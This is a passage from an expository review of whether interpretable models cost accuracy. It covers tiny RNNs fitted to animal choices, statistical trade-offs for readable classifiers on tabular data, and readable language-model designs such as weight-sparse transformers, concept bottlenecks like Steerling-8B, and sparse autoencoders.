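In the animal tasks, an RNN with a given number of units always predicted better than every hand-built model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. Two units were enough to model the monkeys, while the RNN for mice needed four in a harder task where the consequences of their actions also changed. Larger RNNs did no better. Li and colleagues describe some of the gains over the hand-built models as numerically modest.

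The RNNs had as many changing quantities as the hand-built models they were compared with, but more parameters. RNNs with one or two units had about 40 to 80 parameters, while most hand-built models had two to ten. Researchers can therefore interpret the tiny RNNs through their states but not through their weights. With one unit, the state is a single number that determines the animal's preference. Researchers can plot how this preference changes after each combination of choice and reward, which takes only four curves in the monkeys' task.

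These plots showed patterns that the hand-built models lacked. When one monkey received no reward, the value of its chosen option moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. For example, if the chosen option had a value of 0.8 and the other 0.2, moving 30% of the way would reduce the first to 0.62. Li and colleagues added this rule to a reinforcement-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit RNN. Like the two-number RBM for Dicke states, the new model is a simple formula that researchers found by examining a trained network.

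They also tested whether the method could recover known strategies by simulating reinforcement-learning and Bayesian agents. The tiny RNNs predicted the agents' choices as well as the models that generated them did, and the best RNN had as many changing quantities as the agent.

These tasks were probably too simple for the size limit to matter. Li and colleagues say they expected a few units to be enough, because the animals had only two options and made every choice in the same situation. A shortage of data may also have favoured small networks, since adding units sometimes made predictions worse. The RNNs needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from one animal before they outperformed the hand-built models.

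People in these experiments typically make only 150 to 200 choices each. To compensate, Li and colleagues trained one large network on all the participants and then trained a small RNN for each person to match the large network's predictions. In a test on one mouse, this method reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

In the human tasks, which had continuously varying rewards or up to six possible actions, the RNNs that best predicted people's choices had 5 to 20 units. RNNs with two to four units still outperformed hand-built models that tracked the same number of quantities. A state with more than two numbers is hard to plot, so Li and colleagues used linear approximations to summarise how the state changed. The networks they interpreted this way for the human tasks had only three or four units, fewer than the most accurate networks.

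## Must a readable model be less accurate?

When researchers restricted recurrent networks to make them readable, the networks matched standard ones on simple tasks and did worse on some harder ones. Researchers have long disputed whether this holds for machine learning in general. Most of the dispute concerns tabular data, such as medical records or loan applications, in which each column has its own meaning.

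In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that the most accurate predictions generally come from complex methods rather than simple, interpretable ones. Many later researchers took this for granted. For example, a 2015 healthcare study, quoted in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020), claims that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility".

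In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) describe a trade-off between readability and expressive power, the range of functions a model can approximate. Newton's law of gravity is easy to read because it has a simple form with one adjustable number, the strength of gravity. A large neural network can approximate far more functions but has too many parameters to read. They argue that researchers have to give up readability for this range when the right function is unknown or very complex. They don't measure the trade-off, and they call their ranking of models subjective. They advise physicists to choose the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, which implies that a readable model can be adequate when the task is simple.

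The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that on structured data with meaningful variables, simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, she also gives examples in which choosing an interpretable model considerably improved predictions.

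Rudin's claim is about a particular kind of data, while Gambhir and colleagues are concerned with what a model can represent at all, so both can be right. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models for a task is interpretable.

### What a restriction does to accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues avoid defining interpretability. They start with a large class of classifiers and suppose that someone has judged which of them are interpretable, without looking at the training data. Learning means choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data, either from the whole class or from the interpretable part of it. The error on new data is then a sum:

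error on new data = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the class. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse one because the data are limited. Restricting the class to interpretable classifiers can never reduce the approximation error, because the best interpretable classifier also belongs to the larger class. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit noise.

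A small example shows the tradeoff between the two errors. Suppose each record contains the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and all 1,024 possible records are equally likely. The unrestricted class contains every lookup table from records to predictions. The readable class contains only rules that copy or reverse the answer to one question. The outcome follows some pattern in the answers, but noise reverses it 10% of the time, so no classifier can have an error below 10%.

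| Pattern behind the outcome | Training records | Error of one-question rule | Error of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to question 1 | 1,024 | 10% | 29% |
| Answer to question 1 | 102,400 | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of questions 1 to 3 | 512 | 30% | 37% |
| Majority of questions 1 to 3 | 1,024 | 30% | 29% |
| Majority of questions 1 to 3 | 102,400 | 30% | 10% |

In the first row, the lookup table has a lower training error than the rule, about 6% compared with 10%. It does much worse on new data because it has memorised noise and guesses at random on the 37% of possible records that never appear in training. With 100 times as much data, both problems disappear and the two classifiers are equally accurate. Choosing a readable model does not reduce accuracy in this case because the readable class contains the right rule.

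When the outcome depends on the majority of three answers, no one-question rule can have an error rate below 30%. The readable class is still more accurate than the other class with 512 records and about as accurate with 1,024, but with 102,400 it is 20 percentage points less accurate. The amount of data alone can therefore determine whether the readable class is more or less accurate on the same task.

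The result also depends on which models we count as readable. A majority vote of three answers is easy to follow, and there are only 960 such rules, including those that reverse some of the answers. Adding them to the readable class would reduce its error to 10% with just 512 records.

A restriction can also make learning slower. In the standard theory, the estimation error is at most about √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of training examples. If the best classifier in the class makes almost no errors, this limit falls to about C/m. Suppose the full class has a capacity of 10 and contains such a classifier, while the readable class has a capacity of 4 and does not. With 1,000 examples, the limits are about 0.01 for the full class and 0.06 for the readable one, ignoring constants. The readable class could then have both a higher approximation error and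 a higher estimation error. These are only upper limits, so they don't show that this will happen on a particular dataset.

Even if an accurate readable model exists, it may be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas with three alternatives, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and no allergy) or (recent travel)". Even when one of these formulas fits the data perfectly, finding an accurate formula of the same form is infeasible in general, under a standard assumption in computer science. An efficient method exists if the answer can instead be a long list of conditions that must all hold, each with three alternatives. For ten variables, it must consider 8,000 such conditions. Every short formula is logically equivalent to one in the longer form, and so equally accurate, but it is much harder to learn. Di Sarra and Roudi suspected a similar problem in RBMs, where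 weights that give a pure triple coupling exist but training rarely finds them.

### When many models are about equally good

Rudin and others have argued that an accurate readable model will often exist. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often describe the same data almost equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

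If many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them may also be simple. Semenova and colleagues calculate the odds for a class of 100,000 models in which the simple ones are a random sample:

| Share of models that are nearly as good as the best | Simple models needed for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

If the Rashomon ratio is 1%, the chance that none of 526 random models is in the Rashomon set is 0.99 to the power of 526, or about 0.5%. The rest of the 1% risk allows for an unlucky sample of training data.

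Simple models are not a random sample, however, and Semenova and colleagues call this assumption artificial. In the example with ten questions, fewer than one in 10^200 lookup tables come within five percentage points of the lowest possible error. This ratio is the same for both patterns, because a table's error depends only on how many of the 1,024 predictions disagree with the pattern. Yet the best one-question rule is adequate for one pattern and 20 points worse for the other. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine whether a particular readable class contains an accurate model.

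A more realistic version of the argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that similar models have similar errors. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set implies that an accurate simple model exists. But this conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption, which is close to what people who believe in the trade-off deny.

Nobody can directly measure the Rashomon set for new data, so Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms of different types. If all of them perform similarly, it is probably worth searching for a simpler model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this advice and describes the evidence for it as a correlation.

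Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On every dataset, training error first fell as the model class grew, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio shrank. The model class at the turning point was often a good choice. This suggests that added complexity soon stops helping on ordinary tabular data, although results for trees and polynomials can't show whether an entirely different type of model would do better.

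### Readable models on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable methods with one another. It tests nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets with two categories.

In regression, the most accurate method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It adds up one curve for each variable, which a person can plot and inspect, and in this benchmark it could also include up to two terms for pairs of variables. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two. Ordinary linear models were among the least accurate. A model can therefore be considerably more accurate than a linear one and still have parts that people can read separately.

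In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly. The other methods' scores overlapped too much to rank them clearly. On individual datasets, however, the gap between the best and worst methods was often substantial, so a researcher who allows only one type of readable model could lose accuracy that another readable type would have kept.

The results for symbolic regression fit the statistical account well. It did best relative to the other methods on small datasets and fell behind as the datasets grew. Tripling its computing time on ten of the larger datasets made almost no difference. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, and the paper concludes that the penalty on long formulas was probably too strict. As in the majority example, the same restriction reduced accuracy more when there was more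 data.

The benchmark measured readability by size, and only within families of similar models:

| Comparison | Effect on size | Effect on accuracy | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a sparsity penalty (lasso), instead of without | fewer non-zero coefficients | no significant difference | both fast |
| Lasso with powers and products of variables, instead of plain lasso | many more terms | better | much slower |
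| Optimised sparse decision trees, instead of ordinary trees | fewer nodes | slightly worse | about 100 times slower |

Making a linear model or a tree smaller reduced accuracy little or not at all here, while restricting the model to straight-line effects reduced it more. The sparse trees needed much more computing time, the kind of drawback that the three-part formulas illustrate.

The researchers also tested the regression models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. The models with powers and products dropped in the rankings, while the plain lasso was more stable. Some of the accuracy gained from the added terms therefore depended on new data resembling the training data.

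The benchmark includes no random forest or standard neural network, so it can't measure how much accuracy people give up by choosing a readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites an earlier comparison of additive models such as the EBM as strong evidence against this trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a less favourable result from 16 drug-research tasks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, beat the main readable model by an average of just under 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper calls this loss limited, but 0.1 is a fifth of the gap between guessing (0.5) and a perfect score (1).

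### A neural network with readable features

A more direct test compares readable and complex models on the same data. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) did this in *XNNTAB* with a neural network designed to be readable. They first trained an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), then a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the MLP's last hidden layer using a larger set of features, only some of which are active at a time. The steps after these features are linear, so they could merge those steps into a single matrix. Each prediction then depends on a weighted sum of the active features.

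One way to describe a feature is to look for a short rule that picks out the training examples that activate it most strongly. In census data, for example, one rule describes people with a capital gain above 34,569.

The network, called XNNTab, was tested on seven datasets. The scores are macro F1, which balances false positives against missed cases and weights every category equally. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

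| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit_g | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
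| Adult | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |

XNNTab scored about the same as the MLP on every dataset, so adding the sparse features did not meaningfully lower performance. It trailed XGBoost by 0.064 on Covertype and by 0.020 or less on the others, except Churn, where it was slightly ahead. The MLP had nearly the same gaps, so they reflect the difference between neural networks and boosted trees more than the effect of making the model readable.

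The gap between the traditional readable models and XGBoost varied widely across datasets. The better of logistic regression and the decision tree scored within 0.015 of XGBoost on Credit_g and Churn, but 0.190 below it on Gesture. On Credit_g, which has only 1,000 rows, logistic regression also beat a random forest, which scored 0.657, as the statistical account predicts for small datasets. However, scores in the study varied by up to 0.032 between test splits, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

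Gesture also shows how the test suggested by Semenova and colleagues can mislead. The random forest, XGBoost and the MLP all scored between 0.596 and 0.638. A researcher who ran only these three might expect a simple model to do nearly as well, but the decision tree scored 0.448. The test is safer if it includes a simple model such as logistic regression, which would have clearly shown the problem here.

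Elhadri and colleagues also compared XNNTab with newer neural networks for tabular data and found mostly similar accuracy. They took the other networks' scores from papers that used a different training procedure, so small differences mean little.

### What the studies counted as readable

The readability of XNNTab, which Elhadri and colleagues call fully interpretable, varies as much as its accuracy. The average rule has about two conditions and is easy to understand. On Spambase, a typical prediction has about three active features, so a person would have to read roughly ten conditions. On Covertype, it has 115 active features and about 250 conditions. XNNTab's predictions were hardest to read on Covertype, where its accuracy also fell furthest below XGBoost's.

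The rules are also incomplete. One rule for the census data describes a feature as women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, but it covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate that feature. Some features that affect the predictions have no rule. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they find the rules post hoc. The meaning of each feature is partly a guess, even though the weighted sum shows exactly how the features produce a prediction.

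Decision trees raise a similar problem. In the XNNTab comparison, Elhadri and colleagues allowed trees of up to 20 levels, which can have about a million endpoints. The 2026 benchmark limited its trees to six levels, or at most 64 endpoints, because deeper trees are hard to interpret. Some of the trees that the XNNTab comparison counted as interpretable may therefore have been too large to read, and their size may partly explain their accuracy.

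Researchers disagree about whether some models are interpretable. Elhadri and colleagues class random forests and XGBoost as black boxes, but Gambhir and colleagues consider ensembles of decision trees fairly interpretable because people can understand how each input determines the output. By that second standard, the most accurate model on six of the seven datasets is interpretable, and the trade-off in the table almost disappears.

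Counting coefficients or nodes is more objective, but size is only a rough guide to readability. Suppose the outcome is "yes" whenever an even number of the ten answers are "yes". Anyone can apply this rule, but a decision tree needs 1,024 endpoints to represent it. A formula with only two coefficients is of little use to someone who doesn't know what its variables mean. The benchmark therefore shows that some models can be made smaller with little loss of accuracy, which may or may not help the people who use them.

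*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a person if that person, after translating the inputs into familiar terms, reaches the same answers as the model. Interpretability is then a matter of degree, because the answers may match for some inputs and not for others. Researchers can't check every input except in the smallest models, since even 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10^30 combinations, but they could test people on a sample.

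Neither the benchmark nor the XNNTab study ran such a test. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The study also found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

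## What does readability cost in large neural networks?

A readable model of tabular data can predict directly from the columns, but a language model starts from tokens (words or fragments of words) and has to learn its own internal variables. A single unit in such a network often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity.

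A readable network can have three kinds of drawback. It can predict less accurately than a standard network of the same size. It can match the standard network's accuracy but need more computation to train. Or it can match the standard network on both accuracy and training computation, but still leave part of its own computation unexplained. A study that reports only one of these drawbacks can understate the disadvantages of making a network readable.

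Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. More training compute lowers the loss at a fairly regular rate, so a gap in performance can be converted into a gap in compute. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fitted this relation to standard autoregressive models and found that the best achievable loss L falls with compute C as

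L ∝ C^(−0.060)

Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 4%. If a readable model's loss were 10% higher than a standard model's and fell at the same rate, the readable model would need about five times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, surveyed designs with built-in interpretability and marked each against ordinary networks. These are some of the marks:

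| Design | What is meant to make it readable | Training cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear units | inputs open and close pathways | low | better |
| Bilinear layers | weights give interactions between pairs of inputs | high | similar |
| Weight-sparse transformer | very few connections | very high | worse |
| Strict concept bottleneck | every prediction depends only on named concepts | low | worse |
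| Concept bottleneck with an extra channel | named concepts, plus unnamed information | low | similar |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | adjustable curves that people can plot | high | undecided |

The table doesn't show how much of each network people can read or how much remains unexplained. According to the survey, researchers mostly rely on substitute measures such as sparsity, which don't reliably reflect what people understand.

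### Changing one function or layer

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, an activation function for transformers. It multiplies each unit's input by the softmax of all the inputs in the layer. If four units receive inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The strongest unit keeps most of its value and the others shrink almost to zero, which makes the network less likely to spread one feature over many units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, write that this change increased the share of units that respond to a single recognisable concept, without making the model's predictions worse.

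Later designs also limit how many units are active at once. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found that a moderate limit improved the trade-off between readability and loss, while a strict one made it worse.

Another option is to change how a layer combines its inputs. A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out the gate function, so each output is a product of two weighted sums. With two inputs, for example:

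(x_1 + 2x_2)(3x_1 − x_2) = 3x_1² + 5x_1x_2 − 2x_2²

The coefficient of 5 measures how strongly the two inputs act together, much like a pair coupling in an RBM. Researchers can calculate it from the weights without running the network on any data. But a layer with 2,048 inputs has about 2.1 million such coefficients for each output, and two bilinear layers in a row create products of four inputs.

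The high training compute that the survey reports for bilinear layers is puzzling, because a bilinear layer needs the same multiplications as a GLU of the same size and omits the gate. GLUs seem to improve predictions with little extra compute, but their gates don't have to close completely, and Gao, Meng and colleagues report no measurement showing that GLUs make a network easier to interpret.

### Removing most of the weights

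Gao and colleagues limited the connections instead. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit is connected to only a few others.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and measured readability with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value.

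The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit from the full network severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At the end of the string, one of them uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal. The main components have 41 connections in total, so a person could realistically check what else they do.

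Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had looked for is better evidence for the explanation than a neat diagram.

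Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, yet each still took a researcher about a day. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

At a fixed network size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Gao and colleagues plot this tradeoff as a curve, which shifts toward lower loss and smaller circuits as the network gets wider. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both measures because it has more possible positions for those weights.

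The wider network also contains more zeros, which still take up computing time. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. One common chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. The survey nevertheless lists sparse models as needing little compute to run.

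If the relation between loss and compute given earlier also held here, a 100- to 1,000-fold gap in compute would correspond to a loss about 30 to 50% higher at equal compute. This is a rough estimate, because that relation came from models of web text. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think weight-sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

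A gentler method penalises connections instead of forbidding them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes a version that made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small.

### How many of the remaining weights can people explain?

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may do something different in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested single weights on general text. They removed one weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Removing one weight, for example, changed predictions mainly near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

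To check a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied. If this reversed 80% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else instead reversed 20%, the rule scored 0.8. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Weights with a rule that works on the original text | Weights with a rule that works reliably on new text |
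|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold. In the sparse models, the share drops from the middle column to the last mostly because of a stricter test, which requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text. On a single new sample, 35.3% and 17.2% of these models' weights still passed. In Pythia-70m, the share fell from 12.0% to 5.0% on a single new sample, which suggests that many of its rules fitted only the original text.

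Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Weights with a large effect on the loss were interpretable more often, at about a quarter of them in the sparse models. Each rule describes only when a weight matters, so a person would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers. If the second step is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of concepts, so a person can see how much each one contributed.

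A strict bottleneck discards everything the concepts leave out. Suppose a language model's concepts include "geography" and "capital cities" but no individual countries. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" then have the same concepts, so the model must make the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, its best prediction is a probability of one half each for Paris and Madrid.

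Most newer concept bottleneck models add a channel for information that the concepts miss. The survey rates their performance as similar to that of ordinary networks. The extra channel may also carry information about the named concepts, which would make the displayed concepts a poor guide to the prediction. CB-LLM, a language-model version from 2025, uses adversarial training to remove this information from the channel.

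The concept labels also have to be right. Labelling by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another AI model to do it. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested three vision-language models on copies of one image with increasing amounts of red. The models' answers differed in most cases, and two models could change their answer when the images swapped places. For one model, matching its internal representation of each image to examples of known redness ranked the images perfectly, so it had information about redness that its answers didn't reflect.

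### Constraints in training or in the architecture

Researchers can encourage a network to rely on concepts by adding a penalty during training, or they can design the architecture so that it can use only concepts. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two methods in controlled experiments. For example, a classifier might be meant to recognise apples by their roundness and size rather than by the background. A penalty discourages it from using the background in the training images, but it may still do so in unfamiliar ones. If the architecture gives it only roundness and size, it cannot use the background.

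Barbiero and colleagues report that restrictions imposed by a penalty held only approximately, and only for data like the training data, while built-in restrictions held for every input. They also report that language models with built-in restrictions performed as well as equivalent standard models, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

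This match in performance depends on a second component, the residual, which adds whatever the concepts miss. Barbiero and colleagues train the concept part as if the residual did not exist, and train the residual to correct its errors. The residual therefore can't replace what the concepts could do, and switching it off leaves exactly the model that training on concepts alone would have produced.

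This design keeps part of the network readable but doesn't make the rest readable. If the concepts give "apple" a score of +0.5 and the residual adds −2, the network rejects "apple" for reasons that the concepts don't show. Barbiero and colleagues point out that concepts computed from an input can't contain more information about the answer than the input does. If the concepts omit something useful, the network has to get that information elsewhere or lose accuracy. The residual avoids the loss of accuracy but leaves the explanation incomplete, so the trade-off remains.

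### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The largest test of concept bottlenecks is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues developed it, and most of the figures are their own. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens with these concepts.

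Steerling splits its final hidden state into three parts, h = k + u + ε. The vector k combines the named concepts, u combines about 101,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The next step is linear, so the score for any token y, whose output weights are w_y, splits exactly:

score(y) = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small networks with and without it over about three orders of magnitude of compute. They used autoregressive models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. In both types, loss fell faster with compute when the network had the concept layer. The exponent relating loss to compute changed from −0.060 to −0.070 for the autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, this would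 lower the concept model's loss relative to the standard model's by about 7% for autoregressive models and 12% for diffusion models.

The performance penalty therefore did not grow over the range tested, which is the most encouraging result for built-in interpretability in large networks. But the concept models' loss fell more steeply partly because the smallest ones were so inefficient. The number of concepts was fixed, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale, compared with 4% in Steerling. Extending the steep trend to Steerling's compute predicts a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that allows the improvement to level off predicted 2.61.

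Madsen and colleagues describe the reduction in performance as a small, fixed offset. Their results at 8 billion parameters can't confirm this, because they compare Steerling with other developers' models, which differ in data and design. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those models' scores, although they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. By the earlier relation, that much extra compute would lower a standard model's loss by 4 to 15%. Benchmark scores don't change in proportion to loss, but Steerling's lower compute could plausibly explain much of the gap. Comparing Steerling with the same model trained without concepts would give a much clearer answer.

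The third drawback, incomplete explanation, is easier to see. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs, and report 88% for Steerling, including unlabelled concepts. For example, if the named concepts contribute 2, the unlabelled ones 1 and the remainder −0.5, the measure gives 3/3.5, or 86%, even though the named concepts supply only 57%.

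Removing ε would have forced the measure to 100%, but when they tried this in a smaller model, performance fell so much that they kept ε. Their experiment therefore shows a trade-off between performance and complete explanation, even if the concept layer as a whole reduces performance only slightly.

Madsen and colleagues also report that readability improves with scale, based on four measures that all improved with compute. Training directly encourages three of these: detecting the labelled concepts, keeping named and unlabelled concepts separate, and leaving little in ε. Improvement on these three is therefore expected, just as a falling loss is. The fourth is better evidence because training doesn't target it. For this measure, a language model rated how well the tokens each concept promotes match the concept's name, and Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5. Nobody in this test checked whether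 people could use the concepts to predict what the model would do.

Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling independently and found that its next-token predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of the named concepts. They left the unlabelled concepts out of this analysis, so it covers only part of the computation. They add that even 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect or combine.

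Another claimed benefit of Steerling is that people can correct it without retraining, by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state or subtracting it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling and a standard model, Qwen 2.5 7B. According to its title, mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". However, the study describes Steerling's concepts as medical, while Madsen and colleagues drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so a poor match between concepts and task may have contributed to the failure.

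### Training first and analysing afterwards

All these designs require a new network. The rival approach is post-hoc analysis of a standard network, which leaves the network's performance unchanged.

The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which XNNTab applied to tabular data. In a language model, it learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of features:

h = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + error

Each d_i is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states that represents one feature, and f_i is the strength of that feature for the current text. Training makes the error small while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far more than the layer has units, so it can separate features that overlap in the original network. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

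To measure how much the error matters, researchers can replace h with the sum of features alone and run the rest of the network. The increase in loss measures what the features miss. By the earlier relation, if the loss rises by 10%, the altered network predicts about as well as a standard one trained with a fifth of the compute. The original network is unaffected, but the features don't explain everything it can do.

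The error has the same role as ε in Steerling. Both approaches divide a hidden state into features that people can try to name and a remainder that they can't. Steerling learned to make its predictions with its features, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are only estimates of those that an already trained network uses. Madsen and colleagues object that a feature can help reconstruct a hidden state even if the network doesn't use it in its computation.

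Explaining how features produce one another is harder than listing the features. According to Gao and colleagues, an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, which built circuits from autoencoder features, needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. The string circuit found by Gao and colleagues has only nine connections, but it performs a much simpler task.

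In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a related method to models that companies offer to customers. They used transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features, and drew graphs of the features that led to a particular answer. According to Gao and colleagues, this produced circuits for a variety of behaviours but did not fully explain why attention heads focus on particular tokens. The general connections between features were also noisy, so researchers had to draw a new graph for each prompt. Later work made progress on attention, but the explanations were usually still complicated because features were spread over several heads. These methods can explain much about how a large model reached one answer, but they don't yet give a readable description of the whole network.

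It takes much less work to read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5's predictions depended on the same internal information as its written reasoning. The model scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch). The reasoning can sound plausible even when it leaves out most of what determines the next token.

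Gao and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' hidden states. In the sparse model, they found a unit that recorded the type of quotation mark. Changing this unit and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

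The dense model keeps its performance under this arrangement, and the extra compute goes into the sparse copy. Both models in these experiments had only four layers. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse copy on one narrow but important type of behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.
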